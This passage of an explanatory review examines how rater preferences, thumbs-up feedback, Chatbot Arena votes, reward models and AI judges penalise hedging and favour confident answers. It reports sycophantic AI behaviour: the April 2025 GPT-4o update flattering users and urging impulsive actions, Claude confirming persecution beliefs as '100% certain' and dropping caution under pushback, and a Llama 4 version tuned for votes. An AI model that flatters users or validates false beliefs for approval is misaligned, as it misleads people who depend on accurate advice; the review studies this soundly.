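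The expert figures are rough, since each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons. Wu and Aji's results are about spotting errors. They didn't vary how confident the answers sounded, so the results aren't direct evidence of whether experts like hedges.

### Slightly weaker preferences among experts

MultiPref, one of the three datasets that Findeis and colleagues analysed, can be used to compare experts with non-experts on ordinary preference data, without planted errors. Each pair of responses has two choices from experts, two from non-experts and one from an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues split the human choices into two expert and two non-expert sets and measured each set's preferences with the same strength score as before.

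| The answer is more ... | Experts (two sets) | Non-experts (two sets) | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Structured in its formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Formal in its language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

All the groups had similar preferences, which were weakest among experts and strongest in the AI judge. The differences are small. In terms of choices, experts picked the longer answer about 66% of the time and non-experts about 69%. But the two sets within each human group never differed by more than 0.02, so at least the gap in preference for longer answers is unlikely to be chance.

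Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb than experts, and that the AI judge may follow even simpler ones. An expert who weighs whether an explanation is sound will sometimes choose the shorter, plainer answer. Alternatively, the experts may just have chosen less consistently. Random choices would weaken every preference in the same way, regardless of what the rater knew.

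The comparison doesn't include confident wording. It shows only the five traits with the widest gaps between groups, so the gap for confident wording can be at most about 0.06. That could still be a large difference relative to the preference for confidence in MultiPref as a whole, which is only 0.06. Experts could score 0.03 and non-experts 0.09, or the two groups could score the same. With scores of 0.03 and 0.09, experts would have picked the more confident answer about 57% of the time and non-experts about 70%, in the 22% of pairs where the annotator saw a difference in confidence.

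In a smaller analysis of 1,000 pairs, Findeis and colleagues found that both experts and non-experts favoured confident statements, and that non-experts had the stronger preference for seven of the ten leading traits. The experts' score for confidence was the 0.21 given earlier, but the table has no column for non-experts. Their score could be calculated from the released annotations. Expertise therefore doesn't remove the preference for confident answers in this data, and it may or may not weaken it.

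Even a clear difference in the averages would be hard to interpret, as the made-up example with 60% and 62% shows. A better test would show experts and non-experts the same answers with and without a hedge, on both settled and open questions. Experts should prefer the hedged version mainly on the open questions.

Much of the disagreement between raters is also about matters that expertise can't settle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that MultiPref's raters disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Of the disagreements the researchers examined by hand, 38% involved length, 20% involved formatting, and only 14% involved errors in an answer. The last figure may be too low, since the people sorting the disagreements could miss errors too, but it suggests that better fact-checking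 would resolve only a minority of disagreements.

In one example, Zhang and colleagues illustrate a disagreement about length with two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer sets out factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. The disagreement could equally be about hedging, because some people will find "it depends" honest and others useless, and a jeweller's expertise could not settle who is right.

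### Hedges and errors in medical answers

Medicine is a better place to look for the effects of expertise, because doctors can often say whether a question has a settled answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses criteria that physicians wrote. A language model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers against them. To check that grading, physicians also judged for themselves whether answers met 34 of the criteria. These 34 fall into seven groups, one of which is about hedging. For part of the test, physicians also agreed, in a separate process, on what kind of uncertainty each question involves:

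- Information that the user could supply is missing, or the question is ambiguous.
- The medicine itself is uncertain, however much the user says.
- There is no real uncertainty.

These labels make it possible to tell a justified hedge from a needless one. An answer to a question with no uncertainty needs little hedging. If the evidence is unsettled, the answer should make that clear, and if the user has left out something important, the best reply may be to ask for it. Such criteria can also serve as a reward in training.

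In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who disagreed on whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. Across seven groups of cases, disagreement was lowest for hedging (19.2%) and highest for seeking context from the user (30.0%). However, the physicians were applying written criteria, which is easier than deciding from scratch whether a hedge makes an answer better.

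Missing information or ambiguity also made the odds of disagreement among physicians 2.55 times as high as for questions with no uncertainty. For example, if physicians disagreed on 13% of questions with no uncertainty, they would disagree on about 28% of questions with missing information or ambiguity. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, with odds 1.01 times as high as for questions with no uncertainty.

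It is surprising that doctors don't disagree more when the medicine is unsettled. A likely explanation is that they know which questions are unsettled and expect an answer to reflect that. Missing information leaves more room for judgement. If someone asks about a drug dose without giving their age, one doctor may want the assistant to ask, and another may accept a general answer with a warning. Borgohain and Mariathas caution that even missing information accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation is specific to individual cases, and neither the subject nor the wording of the criterion predicts it well.

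HealthBench's analysis has no lay comparison group, but another study shows how lay readers respond to medical answers that doctors rated as inaccurate. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where people ask physicians questions. A language model wrote an alternative reply to each question. Four physicians judged whether the model's replies were accurate, answering yes, maybe or no. Based on their combined scores, 56% of the replies had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy.

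Three hundred people without medical training then took part in three experiments. They couldn't tell the model's replies from the doctors', guessing right about half the time. On average, they rated the low-accuracy replies about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' replies. They also said they would be quite likely to follow the advice, some of which was potentially harmful.

The examples that Shekar and colleagues print suggest that a confident tone doesn't explain this. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor's reply began with a plain "No" and explained that the usual treatment is a tube to drain air from around a collapsed lung. The model hedged, saying it was possible that the surgery "may improve" the condition but that this wasn't guaranteed.

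A reader without medical knowledge could easily mistake the model's hedge for proper caution, but a doctor would see that it presents the wrong operation as a reasonable option. In this case expertise should make a rater like the hedged answer less, because it leaves the user unsure about something the doctor considers clear.

Smoother writing may explain some of the trust in the model's replies. Participants found them easier to understand than the doctors' replies (about 4.5 versus 4.3 out of 5 on average), and some of the doctors' replies contain typing errors and broken sentences. Length is a less likely explanation, since the kinds of reply didn't differ significantly in word count. Presentation also affected physicians. Shekar and colleagues report that these experts rated the model's replies significantly higher when they didn't know the source.

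### When experts rate like non-experts

Expertise in one subject is of limited use in another. A cardiologist reading an answer about eye surgery knows more than most people, but may still have to guess whether a particular figure is right. When guessing, the cardiologist is as tempted as anyone else to rely on the answer's tone. General qualifications such as those of Wu and Aji's experts help a person read carefully, but aren't enough to determine which of two drug doses is correct.

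There is little direct evidence on how expert and non-expert raters differ. Borgohain and Mariathas checked whether physicians disagreed less when they judged answers in their own specialty, and found no effect. But the data didn't record the physicians' specialties, so they inferred each physician's specialty from the questions that physician had judged. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases belonged to the inferred specialty. As they acknowledge, such a rough measure could easily miss a real benefit.

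Time also limits raters. Wu and Aji's experts judged ten comparisons in about 20 minutes, or two minutes each. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check a pair of answers for errors, and median pay across their experiments was a little over £13 an hour. If the error checks paid about that rate, a worker in the second experiment spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, including any searches on Wikipedia or Google.

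Experts who rate answers quickly can use only what they recognise at once. A doctor will notice a dangerous drug combination but probably won't look up a study that the answer cites, and so will judge the citation much as a lay rater would. Training may make this problem worse, because a model trained for approval can become better at misleading evaluators who are short of time.

First impressions can affect raters' judgements. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that the model had written for a different request. Workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as containing more factual errors and contradictions. Neither depends on the request, and workers had been told to judge facts regardless of it. Having decided that an answer was bad, they apparently found more wrong with it. An assertive opening could have the opposite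 effect and make readers less inclined to look for mistakes. Specialists' knowledge does not prevent this, though it might give them more chances to correct the first impression.

Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from workers who had first checked the answers for errors and from workers who hadn't. The checkers' scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error. Some of this may be because checkers wanted to be consistent, or because each checker's score reflected the errors they had personally noticed. Still, people seem to give errors more weight when they have to look for them before giving an overall score. An expert who only has to click on the better of two answers may never apply their knowledge.

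## Feedback from product users: thumbs, votes and approval

Paid raters judge answers to questions that a developer assigns, often with instructions and some time to check facts. Users of a chat assistant rate answers to their own questions, only when they feel like it and usually right after reading.

Users know better than any rater what they wanted from an answer. Someone who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift knows whether they were hoping for a checklist or a verdict. But users are often badly placed to judge whether an answer is true, and they rate it before they have acted on it. A person who asks whether two medicines are safe to combine can press thumbs-up on a firm "yes" and learn only later, or never, that it was wrong. A hedge that sends them to a pharmacist may be more useful, but when they rate it they can judge it only by the inconvenience.

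Because rating is voluntary, the users who rate are also not representative. Suppose 1,000 people get an answer, and 800 find it fine, 100 are delighted and 100 are annoyed. If 1% of those who find it fine and 10% of the delighted users press thumbs-up, and 20% of the annoyed users press thumbs-down, the developer receives 18 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Only 47% of the ratings are positive, although 90% of the users were satisfied. If the annoyed users stopped rating, approval would rise to 100% with no change in the answers.

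### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Besides flattering users, it was, in OpenAI's words, "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

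OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

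A made-up example shows how an added signal can do this even if the original one still favours the better answer:

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 50% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

With these scores, the flattering answer ranks first once thumbs feedback accounts for more than 40% of the total weight. OpenAI did not publish its real weights.

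OpenAI had three chances to notice the problem before release. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the new version based on the users' response despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

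The A/B test was a poor safeguard in this case. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, and the update had just added those ratings to the reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to give hands-on testing more weight. It said it would treat faults such as hallucination, deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try a model early. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should help with advice that people come to regret, but it can't do much about confident errors that users never discover.

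Neither account mentions hedging or calibration. The documented fault was agreement and flattery, so the case is not direct evidence that training on thumbs ratings makes a model hedge less. The case also doesn't isolate the effect of those ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no comparison with a version trained without the new signal. It does show that a model can please its users and pass its developer's tests while getting worse. A bias toward confident answers could presumably go undetected in the same way.

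### How agreement distorts confidence

Sycophancy affects calibration more directly when a user has already expressed a belief. An assistant that simply agrees with that belief bases its confidence on the user instead of the evidence. Suppose users propose answers to 100 questions and 60 are right. An assistant that agrees with all of them at 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.30, and its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it instead echoes each user's confidence, it is as well calibrated as the users were, and they learn nothing from its answer.

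The distortion can also make an assistant too doubtful, so that it hedges on a correct answer more than the evidence warrants because the user is suspicious of it. A user's opinion can be evidence, particularly if the user knows the subject, so it is reasonable for the assistant to adjust its confidence in response, but only as far as the opinion is informative.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) summarises its subject as the tendency of models to give answers that users rate favourably over answers that are true. The 2026 paper examines conversations with Anthropic's Claude and includes examples of agreement turning into certainty. In one group of conversations, Claude used boosters such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain", which the evidence did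 not justify, to support users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In another group, about medical conspiracy theories, it dropped its caution after users pushed back.

Do people reward agreement with a mistaken belief? The three datasets that Findeis and colleagues analysed suggest that it depends on whose belief it is. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, while MultiPref's raters judged answers to prompts that other people had written. The table gives the share of pairs won by the answer with more of each trait, leaving out pairs where the AI annotator saw no difference:

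| The answer ... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees more with the user | 65.5% | 56% | 52% |
| Reinforces the user's beliefs more | 68% | 56.5% | 50% |
| Agrees with the user even if factually incorrect | 64.5% | 46% | 32% |

Arena voters favoured the answer that went along with a mistake by about two to one, and MultiPref's raters rejected it by about the same margin. The evidence in the last row is weak, however, because the annotator found such a difference in only 5% of the Arena pairs and 2% of the MultiPref pairs. It was also not good at recognising errors, matching the researchers' own labels only 64% of the time when asked which of two answers was more factually correct. The datasets also differ in their prompts and models. Still, people might well be more forgiving of an answer that repeats a mistake when the mistake is their own.

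Findeis and colleagues also compared ten later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, on 500 Arena prompts. The models varied a lot in flattery. Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented the user's question far more than GPT-4o did (a strength of 0.55), but Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost level with it (0.03). All ten models were within about 0.02 of GPT-4o on agreeing with users who were wrong. This is weak evidence of how they behave under pressure, because few ordinary prompts contain a mistaken belief to agree with.

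### What Claude's users approved of

*Who's in Charge?* also connects this behaviour to thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that an exchange will distort a user's beliefs or that the user will hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, most often through sycophantic validation.

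To see what users thought of such exchanges, they classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Across subjects, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than rated conversations overall.

Approval was well below average when users had begun to see the consequences. These users had apparently acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgements, and showed signs of harm. They often expressed regret, for instance after sending a message that Claude had drafted for them. Approval stayed above average where users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A confident wrong answer can get a thumbs-up for the same reason.

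These figures are hard to generalise because, as Sharma and colleagues warn, the conversations people choose to rate may over-represent problematic ones. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, but that may partly reflect a change in who was rating. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and other kinds of conversation make up more of the sample. The thumbs also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users who come looking for validation may simply be more likely to give a thumbs-up when they get it.

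Developers do not have to train their models directly on this approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each one 32 times, and the reward model chose among the answers. Having it choose from more answers did not change the share of disempowering replies much. So the reward model did not favour these replies the way users seemed to, but it did not reliably reject them either.

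### Llama 4 Maverick in the voting arena

Public votes give developers another reason to please users, because a high rank is good publicity. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, voters don't know which two models they are comparing. The site reveals the names after the vote and, according to Arena's *FAQ*, counts only votes cast while the models were anonymous.

In April 2025, Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick while a different, experimental version was competing on the site. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, so Findeis and colleagues could give the same prompts to the public version and compare the answers.

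For a comparison of two models, the strength score is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked the first model for a trait, minus the share in which it picked the second. A score of 0.92 means the first model's share was 92 percentage points higher.

| Trait | Arena version compared with public version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More enthusiastic in tone | 0.95 |
| Compliments the user's question more | 0.92 |
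| More empathetic | 0.84 |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −0.03 |
| More formal in its language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

The model that Meta customised for votes was long-winded, excitable and full of compliments. It acknowledged uncertainty only slightly less often than the public version (margin of error −0.06 to −0.01). Arena voters mildly prefer confident statements, but Meta's version mostly differed in other ways. Findeis and colleagues published only the ten traits at each end of the comparison, and confident statements are in neither group. The score for confident statements could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.83, so the arena version may still have sounded much surer than the public one.

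A developer can also adapt to votes without training on them, by entering several versions and releasing the winner. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that developers tested models privately on Arena without disclosing it, and that scores were published selectively. Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one the public will get. Developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results privately.

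### Style controls

Arena tries to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the original method, which adds style to the formula that turns votes into ranks:

chance that the left answer wins = σ(β_left − β_right + γ × z)

Each model has a strength β, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. The function σ converts the total into a probability. For length, z is the difference in token counts divided by their sum, so z is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates β and γ together, so the site can rank models by β with the measured effect of style removed.

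The first version of Arena's style controls adjusted for length, headers, bold text and lists. Length had the largest effect. With the controls on, GPT-4o-mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In 2025, Arena added controls for the number of emojis and for tone, rated on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. With the new controls, the experimental version of Maverick dropped in rank.

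None of these controls adjusts for confidence. "Neutral" in the tone scale means calm and factual, which can describe both a plain statement and a hedged one. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for August 2025 to October 2026 lists corrections for other biases, such as a preference for the answer on the left, but none for hedges or boosters. The method could include such a correction, since Li and colleagues suggest words associated with refusal as a possible style feature. But confidence is harder to adjust for than emojis, because confident answers are more often right, and removing the whole effect of confidence would also remove some of the credit for being right.

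Since July 2026, Arena has offered a ranking, which users can switch on, that combines votes with the correctness of the claims in each answer. In *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), Arena reports only a weak positive correlation between a model's score from votes and its score for factuality, and notes that a model can be perfectly factual by refusing to say anything informative. The combined ranking should penalise a confident falsehood that voters liked, but it doesn't measure whether an answer expressed the right amount of doubt.

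### User feedback in 2026

Developers have disclosed little about how much weight they now give to user feedback. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that training often includes synthetic data made from written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central role. Arena gives developers conversations from its tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models.

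Some newer measures rely less on a user's first reaction. In June 2026, Arena introduced a ranking of AI agents that draws on what users do next, such as downloading a file, trying again or expressing disapproval. This behaviour reflects the consequences of an answer slightly better than a vote does, but a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to try again. Past preferences can also be used to score new answers without further votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* for July 2026 announces automatic rankings from reward models trained on millions of users' preferences.

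## How reward models and AI judges turn ratings into a penalty on hedging

In most preference data, people dislike hedges only mildly. But the reward model or AI judge that stands in for them may penalise hedges more heavily than they did, and training may then magnify that penalty.

### From a win rate to a reward gap

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for turning paired comparisons into scores. In the form that *RewardUQ* (2026) gives, the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

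P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The Elo formula has the same shape on a different scale.

A reward model learns by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair of answers, training lowers the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the model's score for an answer. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly change it most.

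The formula also converts a win rate into a difference in reward: an answer that beats its rival in a share p of comparisons has a reward log(p / (1 − p)) higher. On Chatbot Arena, the answer that admitted more uncertainty won about 41% of the time, which gives log(0.41 / 0.59), or about −0.36. If the answers were otherwise alike, a reward model that matched those votes would score the more hedged one about 0.36 lower.

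### How training magnifies the gap

The language model then trains for a high score minus the penalty for drift, β × log(p_new / p_start). Suppose training continues until the model can gain nothing more. Every answer must then have the same score after the penalty, because otherwise the model could still gain by moving probability from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one. It follows that

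p_new = p_start × exp(score / β) / Z

where Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the same result, but their β is the inverse of this one. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out when comparing two answers:

odds of hedging after training = odds before × exp(gap / β)

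The table applies this to the Chatbot Arena gap, for a model that starts out hedging half the time.

| β | Odds of hedging fall by a factor of | Share of answers with a hedge after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 38 | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | about 1,450 | 0.07% |

At β = 1, the model hedges exactly as often as voters chose the hedged answer. Smaller values exaggerate the voters' preference. At β = 0.1 the model almost never hedges, although the more hedged answer won four comparisons in ten.

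The calculation assumes that the hedge is the only difference between the answers and that training reaches the optimum. Neither is true in practice. Chatbot Arena answers that admit uncertainty are probably also more often refusals, so part of the 0.36 is likely to be a penalty on refusals. Training runs also tend to stop well short of the optimum. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B with β = 0.01, using about 20,000 prompts once each. At that value, the formula predicts that the odds of hedging fall by a factor of more than 10^15, which is unrealistic for such a short run. Doubling every reward score also has the same effect as halving β, so the same β can have different effects in projects that scale their rewards differently.

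The penalty could also be larger than the formula suggests. As *RewardUQ* points out, a standard reward model gives each answer a single score and does not account for the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. Zhou and colleagues found hedges in only about 5% of the texts they searched, so a reward model could badly overestimate how much people dislike a hedge, and training would still follow its scores.

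### Scores for answer openings

Zhou and colleagues measured a reward model's penalty on hedging directly. They took the OpenAssistant model whose training data they had searched for hedges and boosters, and used it to score 183 question-and-reply pairs. Every question had the form "What is the capital of X?", and each reply was just one of 30 common openings, such as "I think it's", with no city after it. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

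People's choices in the training data follow the same order as the scores, but with much smaller gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 5.89 means the plain opening would beat the hedged one 99.7% of the time, far more often than people chose plain texts over hedged ones.

The test may have widened the gap because none of the replies contained an answer, and "I'm not sure" on its own looks more like a refusal than "It's" does. A fairer test would add the hedge to a complete answer.

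### Confidence scores on identical answers

Leng and colleagues used complete answers and varied a stated confidence score instead of the wording. They started with RewardBench, a test set that pairs each prompt with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer. They added an instruction asking for a confidence level from 0 to 10, then appended a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

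The main test used a standard reward model and a model trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as rewards. Without confidence scores, both models usually preferred the chosen answer to the rejected one. When given two copies of the same answer, whether chosen or rejected, both favoured the copy with the higher confidence score. When the chosen answer had low confidence and the rejected one had high confidence, the models picked the rejected answer much more often than they did without scores.

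Preferring high confidence on a good answer is reasonable, so the bias shows mainly in the rejected answers. Leng and colleagues found it in every other reward model they tried, to varying degrees. The bias was weaker without the instruction that explained the confidence scale, so some of it may come from the reward models treating the number as a grade for the answer. The instruction was to state confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness".

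### Hedged right answers against direct wrong ones

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models score direct and hedged versions of both right and wrong answers. Three of the models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training procedure but start from different language models. The one built on Llama ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test that Leng and colleagues used. The fourth model came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested.

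The questions came from four multiple-choice collections covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general reasoning and factual questions with plausible wrong answers. Each answer had a direct version, "The answer is ...", and a hedged version, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank direct right answers first, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers.

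The first two columns of figures below are simple averages over the four collections.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
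| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| OpenAssistant | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |

All five models usually preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and collection was the Allen Institute's model on the factual questions, which preferred the hedged version 63% of the time. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. The top-ranked Skywork model's accuracy fell by more than that, so a high rank on the standard test doesn't mean a small penalty for hedging.

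The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell the least, but it was already low. In another of the study's tests, on school mathematics, the model preferred the right answer to a wrong one only 49.5% of the time. It also favoured the direct version of a right answer much less strongly than expected from the scores for openings, choosing it between 49% and 79% of the time, depending on the collection and on whether it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly.

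Length probably doesn't explain the penalty on hedging, even though the hedge adds seven words and the four newer models penalise length. When Fein and colleagues stretched right answers to mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477, those models lost between 7.5 and 25 points. Adding seven words should have a much smaller effect than adding about 300. The OpenAssistant model favours longer answers but still marked down hedges.

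The penalty also barely depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. The leading Skywork model preferred the direct version of the right answer 99.7% of the time on academic questions it ranked correctly, and 98.6% of the time on those it ranked wrongly. The model seems to apply a fixed penalty to a hedging phrase, and Fein and colleagues could remove most of that penalty with a simple correction.

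Explicit confidence labels gave more mixed results, with some reward models loosely linking high confidence to correctness. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and recorded which label earned the highest reward. They checked whether the preferred label was higher on questions that the reward model had answered correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for the leading Skywork model, 0.27 for the Allen Institute's and about zero for OpenAssistant's.

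The wording test covers only a single hedge in very short answers, and a "probably" inside a long explanation may lower the reward less. Fein and colleagues didn't train language models on these rewards, so their results measure the penalty on hedging but not its effect on what models write.

### AI judges on right and wrong answers

When an AI judge replaces the human rater, any bias it has against hedges goes directly into the preference data. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduced EMBER, a test for this bias that uses the 20 most frequent boosters and 20 most frequent hedges from Zhou and colleagues' catalogue.

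EMBER has two tasks. In the first, the judge marks answers right or wrong against a reference. Hedges had almost no effect on how the study's nine human judges did this. In the second task, the judge sees two answers to an instruction and picks the correct one. The table gives results for five AI judges, and its figures for the first task cover right answers written by GPT-4.

| AI judge | Accepts a right answer, plain | Accepts a right answer, hedged | Picks the right answer, both plain | Picks the right answer, only that one hedged |
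|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Hedges mostly made the judges harsher. GPT-4o rejected more right answers when they were hedged, and more wrong ones too (88.6%, up from 82.1%). GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of these hedged answers in the first task, but penalised hedges in the second. When both answers in a pair had a hedge, no judge's accuracy changed by more than four points. The judges could therefore still tell right from wrong when answers were hedged, but they were less accurate when only one answer in a pair had a hedge.

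Boosters also counted against an answer, though less than hedges did. In the second task, every judge became less accurate when only the right answer had a booster. Plain statements therefore did best and hedged ones worst, as in Zhou and colleagues' human data and reward-model scores.

A further test shows how this could distort preference data. Llama 3 70B compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time when neither model hedged, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. In Bradley-Terry terms, the hedges lowered the reward for those answers by about 1.57, more than four times the gap on Chatbot Arena. If a reward model learned that penalty, full optimisation at β = 0.5 would cut the odds of hedging by a factor of 23 instead of 2.1.

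Larger judges were generally less affected, and all five judges tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Changing the judges' instructions helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

### Scoring job interviews

AI judges also penalise hedges in answers that aren't simply right or wrong. For *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) collected 100 technical and non-technical job interview questions and paired each with a confident and a hedged answer that had the same content. They chose hedges that weren't meant to suggest a lack of knowledge.

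Seven language models, including Llama 70B and Phi-4, scored simulated ten-question interviews on a five-point scale. Each model scored 20 interviews with confident answers and 20 with hedged ones. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, and all seven models favoured the confident style. The models then decided whether each candidate should advance, and rejected hedging candidates more often.

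The models' explanations were not a reliable guide to this bias. In a sample of 66 interviews in each style, the explanations cited missing detail for 60 of the hedged interviews and 53 of the confident ones, although the content was the same. A developer who read only the explanations could easily conclude that the hedged answers contained less detail.

A hiring score isn't preference data, and the models could be reproducing a human norm for interviews, since human interviewers may also treat hedging as a sign of doubt. That norm would suit a chat assistant poorly because its users need to know when an answer is doubtful.

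### Where the penalty comes from

Human choices are the most obvious source of the penalty on hedging. The OpenAssistant reward model scored plain statements, boosters and hedges in the same order as people had ranked them in its training data. But human choices don't easily explain the size of the penalty in newer reward models. They also don't directly explain the preference for high confidence scores because, as Leng and colleagues note, preference datasets rarely contain such scores. The reward models must have generalized that preference from something else, perhaps people's choices about wording or ordinary text in which high numbers go with praise.

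The penalty may also arise because hedges tend to appear in poor answers, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' tests. A reward model learns to predict which answer won, so it can use a hedge as a sign of a losing answer even if the rater noticed only the error.

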